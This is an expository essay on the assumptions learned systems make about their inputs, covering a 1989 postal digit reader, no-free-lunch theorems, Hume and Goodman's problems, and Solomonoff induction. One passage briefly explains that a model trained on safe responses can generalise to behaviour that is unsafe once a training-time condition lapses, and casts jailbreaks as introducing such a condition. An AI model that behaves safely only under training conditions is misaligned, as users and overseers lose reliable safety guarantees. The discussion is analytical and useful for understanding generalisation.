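# Structural assumptions of learned systems about their inputs, and how to justify or test them

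## What a learned system assumes about its inputs

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, speech recognisers and language models are learned systems. The examples never cover every input the system will meet, so its response to a new input also depends on a structural assumption, which is a claim about how inputs, outputs or the environment are organised that the examples do not entail. The system's answers on new inputs deserve trust only to the extent that this claim is true. Calling the claim an assumption does not mean that the program believes it.

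Designers choose some of these assumptions knowingly. Others come from the training method or from accidents of the training data, and can go unnoticed until the system fails. A small, old system can show the main kinds.

### A machine that reads digits

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a neural network that reads the digits of American postal codes. The network is made of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. The handwritten digits came from envelopes that had gone through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors found the code on each envelope and cut it into single digits. The researchers then scaled each digit to fit a 16 by 16 grid of grey values, so each input is a list of 256 numbers. The output is ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the highest gives the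 reading.

Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs for known examples, called the training data, come close to the right answers. Here the training data were 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits. The researchers held back another 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits as test data, which had no influence on the weights. After 30 passes through the training data, the network misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits. All of the roughly 92 test errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on the handwritten test digits was about 4.6%.

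Anyone who puts this network to work in a sorting office relies on at least four claims that the training digits do not establish.

One assumption is that handwritten digits vary in few ways. Even if every pixel were black or white, the 256-pixel grid would allow 2<sup>256</sup> pictures, roughly a 1 with 77 zeros, and nearly all of them would look like static. The digits people write differ mainly in slant, stroke thickness and how far loops close. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives 8 to 11 as the accepted number of independent ways in which images of the digit 1 vary in MNIST, a later collection of digits on a 784-pixel grid. The eight estimates the survey tabulates run from 7.9 to 84.7, so the claim that digits vary in few ways is easier to defend than any particular number.

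Another assumption is that shifting a digit does not change which digit it is. This is obvious to a reader, but the program receives a list of numbers, and a 3 moved two pixels to the left can differ from the original in more places than an 8 does.

The sorting office also assumes that next month's mail will resemble last month's. The equivalent assumption was false for the handwriting samples collected by NIST, the US standards institute, which later went into MNIST. NIST's training digits came from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high-school students. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), an evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' digits significantly harder. *Cold Case* (2019) recounts that the makers of MNIST mixed the two populations because they wanted the training and test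 sets to be alike. Mixing them does not help a sorting office whose mail starts to come from some other population.

The office's last assumption, that the machine's readings do not change how people write, can be false. When the Soviet Union introduced automatic sorting by postcode in 1971, its envelopes carried a nine-segment outline for each digit, which senders could fill in. This deliberately changed people's handwriting to suit the machines. A sender whose letters keep going astray might make a similar change unprompted, such as closing the loops of her 6s.

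### Error on new inputs

Some vocabulary makes these claims exact. The input distribution is the set of probabilities with which the different inputs occur: how likely the next image is to be this one or that one. Pair each image *X* with the digit *Y* that the writer meant, and the result is a joint distribution *D* over images and digits. The error on new inputs of a reader *f* is then the probability that *f* misreads a fresh draw:

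$$L_D(f) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,f(X) \neq Y\,]$$

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, call this quantity the risk. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows *D*. The test error estimates it if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. If the Buffalo examples were i.i.d., the 3.4% test error would have a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way. They cannot have been exactly i.i.d., because one person wrote all the digits of a postal code with the same pen, so five of those digits provide less information than five digits from five strangers. Exchangeability is a weaker condition that requires only that the examples be equally probable in any order.

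Each setting of the network's weights gives one function from images to digits. The set of all functions that a learner can choose from is its hypothesis class. A reader overfits when its error is much higher on fresh data than on the training data. For example, a program that memorised the 9,840 training images and guessed at everything else would make no training errors but misread about nine new digits in ten. A reader underfits when its error on the training data is already high. A program that always answered "1" would underfit, and would do about equally badly on training and fresh data. A very large hypothesis class can include the memorising program, while a very small one may contain no good reader.

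Many functions in the class fit the training digits about equally well but disagree about other images. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of them. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Without such a bias, a learner cannot generalize beyond its examples. The structural assumption is the claim about the world that must be true for the learner's bias to help.

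### Claims about the function and claims about the distribution

The shift assumption is about the function, that is, which output belongs to an input. It would hold for a shifted 3 even if no envelope ever carried one. The assumption that digits vary in few ways is about the distribution, that is, which inputs occur. So is the assumption that writers do not respond to the machine, that is, that the distribution does not depend on the system's own outputs. The resemblance between last month's mail and next month's can fail through a change in either one. New kinds of handwriting may appear, which changes the distribution, or a familiar shape may change its meaning, which changes the function. For example, many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American may take for a 7. If more of them write to Buffalo, that shape will more often mean a 1.

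The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Checking the shift assumption only requires sliding an image sideways and asking someone what it says, and the answer will not vary from place to place. Checking a claim about the distribution requires a sample of the mail, which can only include mail that has already arrived and may differ from what comes later.

They also make each other harder to test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that the makers of MNIST scaled and centred the digits. Off-centre digits are therefore rare in the test set, and a low test error is weak evidence that a network can read them. The network could badly violate the shift assumption, and nobody would find out until the cropping program changed.

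### Where an assumption can sit

Le Cun and colleagues built the shift assumption into their network's design, reasoning that a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. Each unit in the first layer looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A set of 576 such units covers the whole image, and all of them share the same 26 weights; with separate weights, the set would need 14,976. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. This kind of layer, a convolution, assumes that the same local pattern is meaningful wherever it occurs (*Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, 2026). When such an assumption fits the problem, the learner needs fewer examples.

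A finished system may not satisfy even an assumption that its designers stated. In a convolution, shifting the input shifts the map of detected features by the same amount (equivariance). The network's answer should stay the same (invariance), but the later layers of many networks weigh features by their position. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, trace the fragility of standard convolutional networks largely to those layers, and note that in extreme cases a one-pixel shift changes the answer. Le Cun and colleagues had claimed only "a certain level" of invariance.

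The training procedure can also introduce assumptions, perhaps ones nobody has stated, by favouring some functions over others. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) distinguishes the architecture, which determines the set of possible functions, from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, which selects one of them. According to research reviewed in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026), different optimisers can select different functions at comparable training performance, and an easily learned cue can crowd out a more reliable one. An engineer who chooses an optimiser for its speed therefore also adopts an assumption about digits. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the field has attended much more to how fast optimisers work than to what kind of solution they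 reach.

The border between design and training preference is blurry, and a design choice can carry an assumption that nobody intended. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models while varying the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. Of two standard curves, one did better on natural language and program code and the other on mathematics, yet hardly anyone choosing between them thinks of the choice as a claim about text. Curves they tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on language and code, although the tuning passed only 128 numbers on to the final model. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts in large ones.

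Finally, a trained model can acquire an assumption from its data. Sometimes this is intended. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) reports that networks trained on digits moved at random by up to 8 pixels were far less sensitive to shifts than networks trained on unmoved digits. Because the networks learned this from the data, it may not extend to shifts of images unlike the training set. A model can also acquire an assumption that nobody intended. Suppose that most of the 7s in the Buffalo sample came from one business customer who addressed envelopes with a thick felt pen. A network might then treat a thick stroke as evidence for a 7. The test digits come from the same mail and include that customer's, so the problem would not show up in the test error until the customer changed pens.

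Opacity matters most for assumptions learned from the training data. An engineer can read the shared weights from the network's design. The optimiser's biases are harder to identify, but an engineer can test them by training again with another optimiser and comparing the results. The felt-pen habit exists only in the weights of one trained model. That model is opaque if people cannot translate its internal representations, the patterns of values that an input produces inside it, into claims about pens and strokes. They can search the training data for coincidences, if they still have the data, or guess at the habit and try inputs that would expose it, but a habit that nobody thinks of will remain in the model.

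The problem also occurs in small models. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of their network's test errors to badly segmented digits and another quarter to wrong labels. Some of the other misclassified images were ambiguous even to people. In a few cases the network went wrong "for no discernible reason", even though it had only 2,578 free parameters and its builders had designed every connection. It also correctly read some digits quite unlike any in its training data.

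### What "justified" can mean

Calling an assumption justified may mean that knowledge of the domain supports it. The case for the shift assumption rests on common knowledge about writing and needs no data from Buffalo. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) gives such knowledge a general role, since designers can use it to judge which hypothesis classes could still be expected to contain good classifiers. Appeals to simplicity tend to reduce to domain knowledge as well. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that a preference for simple functions helps only insofar as it encodes empirical facts about the domain. Arguments from the domain can be wrong about ordinary facts. Le Cun and colleagues report that written digits can be broken into pieces or touch each other, contrary to what one would naturally assume, and broken 5s were a regular source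 of trouble.

An assumption may also have passed a test on data. A statistical test's level is how often it rejects a true assumption, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits has been refusing 9% of them as illegible, and the office decides to raise an alarm if it refuses more than 105 of the next 1,000. If nothing has changed and the draws are independent, the alarm still goes off about 5% of the time, which is the test's level. The power is about 92% if the true refusal rate has risen to 12%, but only about 28% if it has risen to 10%. If the handwriting has changed so that the network misreads more digits but refuses no more than before, the power is about 5%, the same as the level. Passing a test is therefore evidence only against the failures that the test had the power to detect.

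Testing whether an assumption is true of the world also differs from testing whether a model follows it. Shifting a picture doesn't change what it shows, but a model may still change its answer. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured how often image classifiers keep their answer after a random shift of the picture by whole pixels. Two ordinary models of the type it set out to improve kept their answer for 83.7% and 91.4% of images.

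Past success is a third kind of support, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe it as the common way to defend a choice of inductive bias. Postal machines have plenty of it. In the 1990s they could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed, and they can now read about 99%, according to Postal Times' *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*. The U.S. Postal Service's *Postal Facts* puts the figure for hand-addressed letters at nearly 98%. These figures count the addresses the machines could read, including any they read incorrectly. They also describe past mail, and a good record on Census employees' handwriting would have been a poor guide to performance on the students' handwriting.

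In the remaining and most practical sense, an assumption may be acceptable because something catches the failures. Le Cun and colleagues set their network to reject a digit when its highest output was too low, its second highest was too high, or the two were too close together. Rejecting 9% of the handwritten digits cut the error on the rest to 1%, although they used the test data to help set the thresholds, which makes the result look better than it should. The Postal Service sends images of addresses that its machines cannot read to people at screens. The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' magazine, reports that 55 centres once employed about 32,000 of these workers. The one centre left, in Salt Lake City, has more than 730 employees and receives about 2.3 million images a day.

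A fallback also depends on assumptions. The network's outputs must show low confidence on the digits it would get wrong, because a felt-pen 1 that it confidently reads as a 7 is never sent to the people in Salt Lake City. There must also be enough people. If a change in handwriting doubled the share of addresses that the machines reject, the centre would receive about 4.6 million images a day with the same staff.

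## Why every learner needs an assumption, and what could justify one

The assumptions behind a digit reader can be justified by knowledge of writing, a test or a good track record, but each of these justifications depends on something else. For example, a test on last month's mail is evidence about next month's only if the two are alike. We can't end this chain with a learner that assumes nothing and relies only on the examples, because a short counting argument rules out such a learner.

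### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for *m* of the inputs. A function that fits what the learner has seen can assign any of the *k* outputs to each of the other *n* − *m* inputs, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit. If we fix the output for one unseen input at some value *y*, the other *n* − *m* − 1 unseen inputs remain free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions give *y* at that input. This count is the same for every *y*, so each possible output at that input is given by 1/*k* of the fitting functions.

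This is the simplest of the no-free-lunch theorems, in the form that Ebtekar and colleagues use. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first versions for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s. Whatever rule the learner follows, its answer at the unseen input agrees with one in *k* of the functions that fit the data, and the data give no basis for choosing among them.

Bayesian and frequentist methods both have this problem. A Bayesian who starts with equal probability on every function ends with equal probability on every function that fits the data, so she still assigns probability 1/*k* to each output at an unseen input. A frequentist who picks a fitting function at random and tests it on held-out inputs will almost always see it fail. If she keeps drawing until one passes, that function will still perform at chance on the inputs she has not checked.

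Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version small enough to check by hand. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so "always predict tasty" has the same tally as "predict the opposite of yesterday".

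### Nineteen inputs

If every function that fits the data gets equal weight, an obvious guess is no more likely to be right than any other answer. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and outputs are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the correct outputs at 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. The obvious guess for the output at 0 is 0. However, about 288 quintillion functions (19<sup>16</sup>) fit the three known values, and each of the 19 possible outputs at 0 is given by about 15 quintillion of them.

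Most people would guess the function $f_1(x) = x$ and answer 0. But consider a rival:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

Here "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ matches all three observations. At 0 it gives 9. Multiplying it out and reducing mod 19 gives a cubic that begins with $x^3 - 4x^2$.

The textbook advice is to choose from a small hypothesis class, because a small class is unlikely to fit the data by luck. This counts against the class of all cubics, which has 130,321 members. Nineteen of them pass through the three observations, one for each possible answer at 0, so a learner that allows every cubic learns nothing about the answer at 0. There are only 361 straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, and only $f_1$ fits the observations. If the three outputs had been random, the chance that any line fit them would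 have been 1 in 19.

But there are also 361 functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Exactly one of them, $f_2$, fits, and a lucky fit is just as rare among them as among the lines. A learner that uses the lines does well if the truth is $f_1$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and the reverse holds for a learner that uses these cubics.

Somebody built the second class after looking at the data, and the one-in-19 figure holds only for a class chosen beforehand. That is a fair objection to how the person chose the class, but it doesn't distinguish the two classes. If someone had written down the second class the day before, the evidence would have supported it as strongly as it supports lines chosen beforehand. Keeping the polynomial degree low also fails as a general rule. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which is easy to describe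 but which low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

Learning theory's standard measures of a class don't settle which assumption to make either. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no classifiers is, stays the same if every classifier's answers are reversed on some fixed set of inputs. By this measure, a class of sensible spam filters is no simpler than the same filters with their verdicts reversed on every message that has an odd number of letters. A designer can use the theory to check that a class is small enough, but not that it is the right one for the task.

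### Why a good record is not enough

Ebtekar and colleagues show that, by the same counting argument, a track record like that of the postal machines cannot justify assuming straight lines, even though straight lines have worked well before and hardly anyone has needed the other class.

Suppose a learner faces *N* problems, each with its own correct function from *n* inputs to *k* outputs, and has seen the first *m* of those functions in full, which is more than it would usually see. There are $k^n$ possible functions, so the assignment of correct functions to problems is itself a function, with *N* inputs and $k^n$ outputs, and the earlier result applies to it unchanged. Every possible function for the next problem occurs in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of the sequences that match the first *m* functions. A learner that has seen a thousand problems, all solved by straight lines, therefore has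 no reason from those problems alone to expect that a straight line will solve the next one.

A toy version of evolution illustrates this. An enormous population of creatures is born with fixed functions on the 19 numbers. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives if its output equals that input. Suppose the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives each day, including the fourth, so three days of selection have not improved the survivors' chances.

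Selection can greatly magnify a slight bias in the starting population, but some bias has to be there first. Suppose one creature in 100,000 computes $f_1$ and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. The share that computes $f_1$ rises to about 6% after three days, 57% after four and 96% after five. Ebtekar and colleagues think nature started with such a bias, because functions that small molecular circuits can compute turn up more often than others.

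David Hume made the general argument in 1748, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it as a fork. Pure logic cannot show that inference from past to future will succeed, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it will fail. Appealing to its past success is circular, because that appeal uses the same kind of inference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as mathematical versions of the first prong. The extension of those theorems to past problems quantifies the second.

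In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added a problem that matters even more for learners. "The future will resemble the past" has no content until someone specifies in which respects, and, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts it, induction cannot certify that choice. Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ continue a pattern in the data. Ebtekar and colleagues give a modern case, in which an AI system is trained on safe responses. For any condition that holds throughout training but not in use, responses that are safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise fit the training just as well as responses that are always safe. Most jailbreaks, the prompts that lead a language model to give answers its safety training should prevent, can be described as introducing such a condition.

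Using a higher procedure to choose which respects matter does not remove the need for a choice, because somebody has to choose that procedure too. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* makes this argument about procedures for judging whether a framework is adequate.

### What the theorems do not show

Wolpert summed up his results by writing that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". On this reading, even cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, is no better justified than a procedure that picks the one that does worst.

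Each answer has the same number of functions, but that makes the answers equally good only if every function gets the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting is itself an assumption, and an extreme one. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, then nothing a learner sees bears on what it has not seen, so equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz for the result that equal weighting, applied to endless sequences of 0s and 1s, puts probability 1 on sequences that no program can compute.

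Wolpert anticipated the objection to his equal weights and replied that, although other weightings favour one method over another, for each that favours *A* there is one that favours *B*. This reply gives equal weight to the weightings themselves, so the same objection applies to it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights, and that his critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof themselves.

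A weaker statement holds without any weights. For every rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Some rules can still be better than others. Gordon Belot has shown that in some prediction problems, every rule has a rival that succeeds in all the same situations and in others too, so no rule is best.

So $f_1$ may still be a good guess, but the theorems show that anyone who prefers it needs a reason beyond the three observations.

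### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that people have been asking the wrong thing of learning methods. Many standard methods take two inputs: the data and a model. The user supplies the model, such as a hypothesis class, and it states the bias openly. We can fairly ask such a method to do as well as possible with whatever model it receives, and mathematicians can prove that several methods do.

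Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Let the class *F* be finite, and let the *t* training examples be independent draws from one distribution. The expected error of the chosen function on new inputs then exceeds the error of the best function in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2t}}$$

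For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this comes to 2.6 percentage points for every distribution. Picking the function with the most mistakes approaches the error of the worst function in the class at the same rate. Picking the one with the fewest mistakes is therefore clearly more sensible, whatever one believes about the world, provided that both methods use the same class and the examples are independent draws. The same reasoning favors cross-validation over choosing the model with the highest validation error.

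A similar defence applies to Bayesian methods, where the model is a prior, a set of probabilities that the user assigns before seeing data. If the prior expresses what the user believes, the Bayesian answer is the best one judged by those beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most practitioners choose priors partly for convenience and so have a weaker guarantee, which is that the method does well if the truth is somewhere in the model.

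All of this is sound, but it doesn't resolve the example of the 19 numbers. The method returns $f_1$ if given the straight lines and $f_2$ if given the second class, with the same guarantee in both cases. The bound only compares the chosen function with the best one in its class, and even that one may be very inaccurate.

Trying a vast number of models does not close the gap, although it makes held-out error surprisingly little less reliable. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider picking the best of 100 million models by their error on 20,000 held-out examples. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on fresh data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error. This makes the held-out error a reliable estimate, but does not guarantee that the error is low.

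Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that both the model and the assumption of independent draws still need justification. They expect the search for one to lead quickly out of machine learning to beliefs that people reached in other ways, and so back to Hume's original problem. They also concede that deep learning fits their picture awkwardly, because a large neural network does not cleanly separate method from model. A postal engineer can defend the shift assumption as her model, but she can't defend a network's tendency to read thick strokes as 7s that way, because she never supplied it and does not know about it.

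### Facts that license one inference at a time

The philosopher John Norton argues that the reasons for a model come from particular facts about the subject being modeled. He calls this a material theory of induction. On his view, no scheme of good inductive inference is universal, not even the Bayesian one.

Someone who has seen three correctly addressed envelopes from one country, each with a five-digit postal code, can reasonably infer that other codes there have five digits, because a single authority sets the format. Someone who has seen three people in a town cross their 7s cannot infer that everyone there does so. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is justified, because handwriting can vary from person to person in a way that a country's postal code format does not.

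Sterkenburg and Grünwald report Elliott Sober's related diagnosis of Hume's mistake. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. If they don't, nobody has to defend a universal assumption.

Critics have replied that the local facts also need support, because people learned them through inferences that relied on further facts, which need support in turn. Thomas Kelly raised this regress as an objection to Norton in 2010. Samir Okasha, who shares the local view, finds a chain of modest assumptions less troubling than one enormous assumption that nobody could test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the local view is closer to how enquiry proceeds, but doubt that this answers the sceptic. Marc Lange objects instead that, in the history of science, people have drawn inductive conclusions with hardly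 any background theory to support them.

The regress is perhaps the lesser problem for someone deciding whether to trust a learned system. Norton's account is useful wherever a person can name the relevant fact, as with shifted digits. A model that answers arbitrary questions would require an enormous list of such facts, which nobody has written.

### Compressible data and a taste for simplicity

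Goldblum and colleagues look instead for one fact that covers most problems, and propose that real data are compressible. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. A string of a million 0s has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Weighting all data sets equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on data without any pattern. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem: if the labels are random and the data set is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

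Real labels differ from random ones, and trained networks can be used to show this. A classifier that does better than guessing can be used to compress the labels, by storing the classifier and the corrections it needs instead of the full list. Goldblum and colleagues did this for most of the tables they tried and for two standard collections of small images, compressing the labels to well below the size of a plain list. This rules out, with very high confidence, that those labels were random.

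The other half of their argument is that networks tend toward simple answers even on data they weren't designed for. To show this, they converted each row of tables on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a small image, with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. The networks did well on new rows. The assumption about local patterns built into a convolution can't explain this, because it makes no sense for the columns of a table. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

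One experiment with language models used number sequences produced by small formulas. The formulas contained only the number 2, the position *i* in the sequence, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's complexity was the size of the smallest formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences as their complexity rose. The 175-billion-parameter version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

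GPT-3 may have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random weights. They had these models generate ten-symbol sequences of two tokens, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. Trained copies favored simple sequences even more strongly.

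The untrained models are the best evidence here, because their preference cannot have come from data. But the evidence is narrow. A model that merely tended to repeat itself would score well on this measure, even if it had no general preference for short programs. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers, the type of network behind these models, fail on some simple recursive problems because they can do only a limited amount of computation on each input. A function can therefore have a very short program and still be hard for the network.

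Later work also points to a simplicity bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite several indications of one, including *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They also describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about wide networks with random weights. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, a disproportionate number compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. This would help explain why even random search can find networks that generalise. Whether the bias towards narrow networks extends to short programs is an open question. A tendency across random networks also doesn't measure the bias of any one trained model.

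If the whole account is right, it would explain why one kind of network has succeeded on so many different problems. But it is circular as a reason to trust the network on the next problem, because the claim that real data are simple summarises data sets people have already collected, many of them because somebody expected to find a pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection more generally, arguing that their result about past problems applies to any argument from empirical success. They also ask what the complexity is relative to.

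### Every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious answer in the 1960s. His learner does not choose a hypothesis class at all. It uses every possible program as a hypothesis and trusts the short ones more. Fix a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program. The prior probability of a string *x* of 0s and 1s is then, in the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025),

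$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. To find the probability of a possible next symbol, the learner adds that symbol to the string so far and divides the probability of the longer string by the probability of the original. Programs that disagree with the observations drop out of the sum.

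Solomonoff's learner is attractive because it has a guarantee that covers every computable rival. A predictor's loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a rival predictor has a program of 100 bits, the total loss of Solomonoff's learner exceeds the rival's by at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.0001 bits per prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue on such grounds in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff induction resolves many puzzles that have troubled other accounts of inductive reasoning.

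One objection is that "short" depends on the language. Somebody could build a universal computer on which $f_2$ is a single instruction and $f_1$ takes pages. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language, so a preference for simplicity rules nothing out unless the language is specified. Defenders answer that translating programs from one computer to another adds only a fixed number of bits, so the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of computer. But this long-run result is little help to someone who has three observations and wants to know the output at 0.

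The other objection is that no program can compute *M*, because doing so would require knowing which programs never finish. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, remarks that one could otherwise regard the prediction problem as solved. The difficulty goes beyond Solomonoff's formula, since Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can be universal. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by supplying at each step the symbol that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor is wrong at every step, but the sequence is computable, so another program predicts it perfectly. Solomonoff's method has practical relatives, such as choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data, but Legg notes that they are less general and need more data.

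Sven Neth combines the two objections in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Defenders answer the objection about language by appealing to the method's long-run behavior, and the objection about computability by appealing to computable approximations. These answers conflict, because no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the original does. Neth concludes that without a principled way to choose the computer, the method is either subjective or useless as a guide to science and to the design of artificial agents.

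The dilemma applies to the thesis of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. Even if language models are such approximations, the convergence guarantee for Solomonoff induction does not extend to them.

### Relative to what is already at hand

Tom Sterkenburg is another critic, most recently in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). Ebtekar and colleagues cite it when they ask what simplicity is relative to and why it should matter. They give up on absolute simplicity and instead favour programs that are short given everything a person can already use, including her software, her data and the internet. They call these resources her information vantage point.

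Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. A person could specify it by writing out the play, or by giving a compressed file to someone with the right software. A one-line download command is enough for a computer with internet access, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who owns a copy. The length of the shortest pointer to the play depends on what the recipient already has. This also reduces much of the worry about the choice of language. If a better programming language exists and people know it, it is part of the vantage point, and a short pointer can specify it.

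The central theorem limits how far any rival predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point. On any data, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the information about those data that is in the rival's code but not in the vantage point, up to a small constant. For example, if a rival's code happens to list the next 100 tosses of a fair coin, the rival predicts them without loss, while Solomonoff induction loses about 100 bits, which is the amount of information about the tosses in the rival's code. A companion theorem shows that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to create such information. An engineer can therefore beat Solomonoff induction by a wide margin only if she is lucky or knows something that the vantage point does not include.

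The older guarantees depended on how complex the process behind the data is in the chosen language, which may well be very complex. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness contributed to earlier scepticism, including a 2016 critique by Sterkenburg. Their bound restricts the competing predictors instead of the process behind the data. It explains what is odd about $f_2$ in the example of the 19 numbers. After the first observation, that 4 goes to 4, anybody could have written a program that guesses $f_1$. A programmer needed all three observations, or equivalent information, to single out $f_2$.

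This is a reason to prefer $f_1$, but it does not show that the output at 0 is 0, or even that it probably is. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure their ideal learner will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better. Even this assumes that everything physical, including engineers, follows computable rules.

The result also holds only for loss measured as surprise. If the learner must commit to an answer and is scored on mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally and speculate that a bound may exist for other kinds of loss, but they have not proved one.

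They do not claim to have made universal prediction computable. The best they offer is an approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more of the computer's time. It predicts about as well as any rival that is both short and fast, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the rival's length. For a rival of only 100 bits, the slowdown would be a factor of around 10<sup>30</sup>. They therefore present the theory as an ideal against which to measure real systems. Neth's point about approximations still applies to those systems, and how closely any of them follows the ideal has to be tested by experiment.

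When a learned system fails, it is useful to ask whether the ideal learner would fail in the same way. For example, image classifiers sometimes use water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. If the ideal learner would avoid this mistake given the same training pictures and prior information, a better general-purpose algorithm may avoid it too. If the ideal learner would make the same mistake, the designers need to add an assumption or more data, such as pictures of ducks on grass. Nobody can run the ideal learner to find out which case applies, but designers can still list what they know about birds that the training pictures leave out.

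## The assumption that inputs have few degrees of freedom

A general preference for short programs gives an engineer no method for getting from 9,840 digits to a working reader. A more concrete starting point is smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. It is usually made exact as the Lipschitz condition, under which the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The argument that counts all functions equally then no longer applies, because smoothness excludes nearly all of those functions, whose outputs vary wildly from one input to the next. For images, however, learning with smoothness as the only assumption would require an impossible number of examples.

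### What smoothness alone would cost

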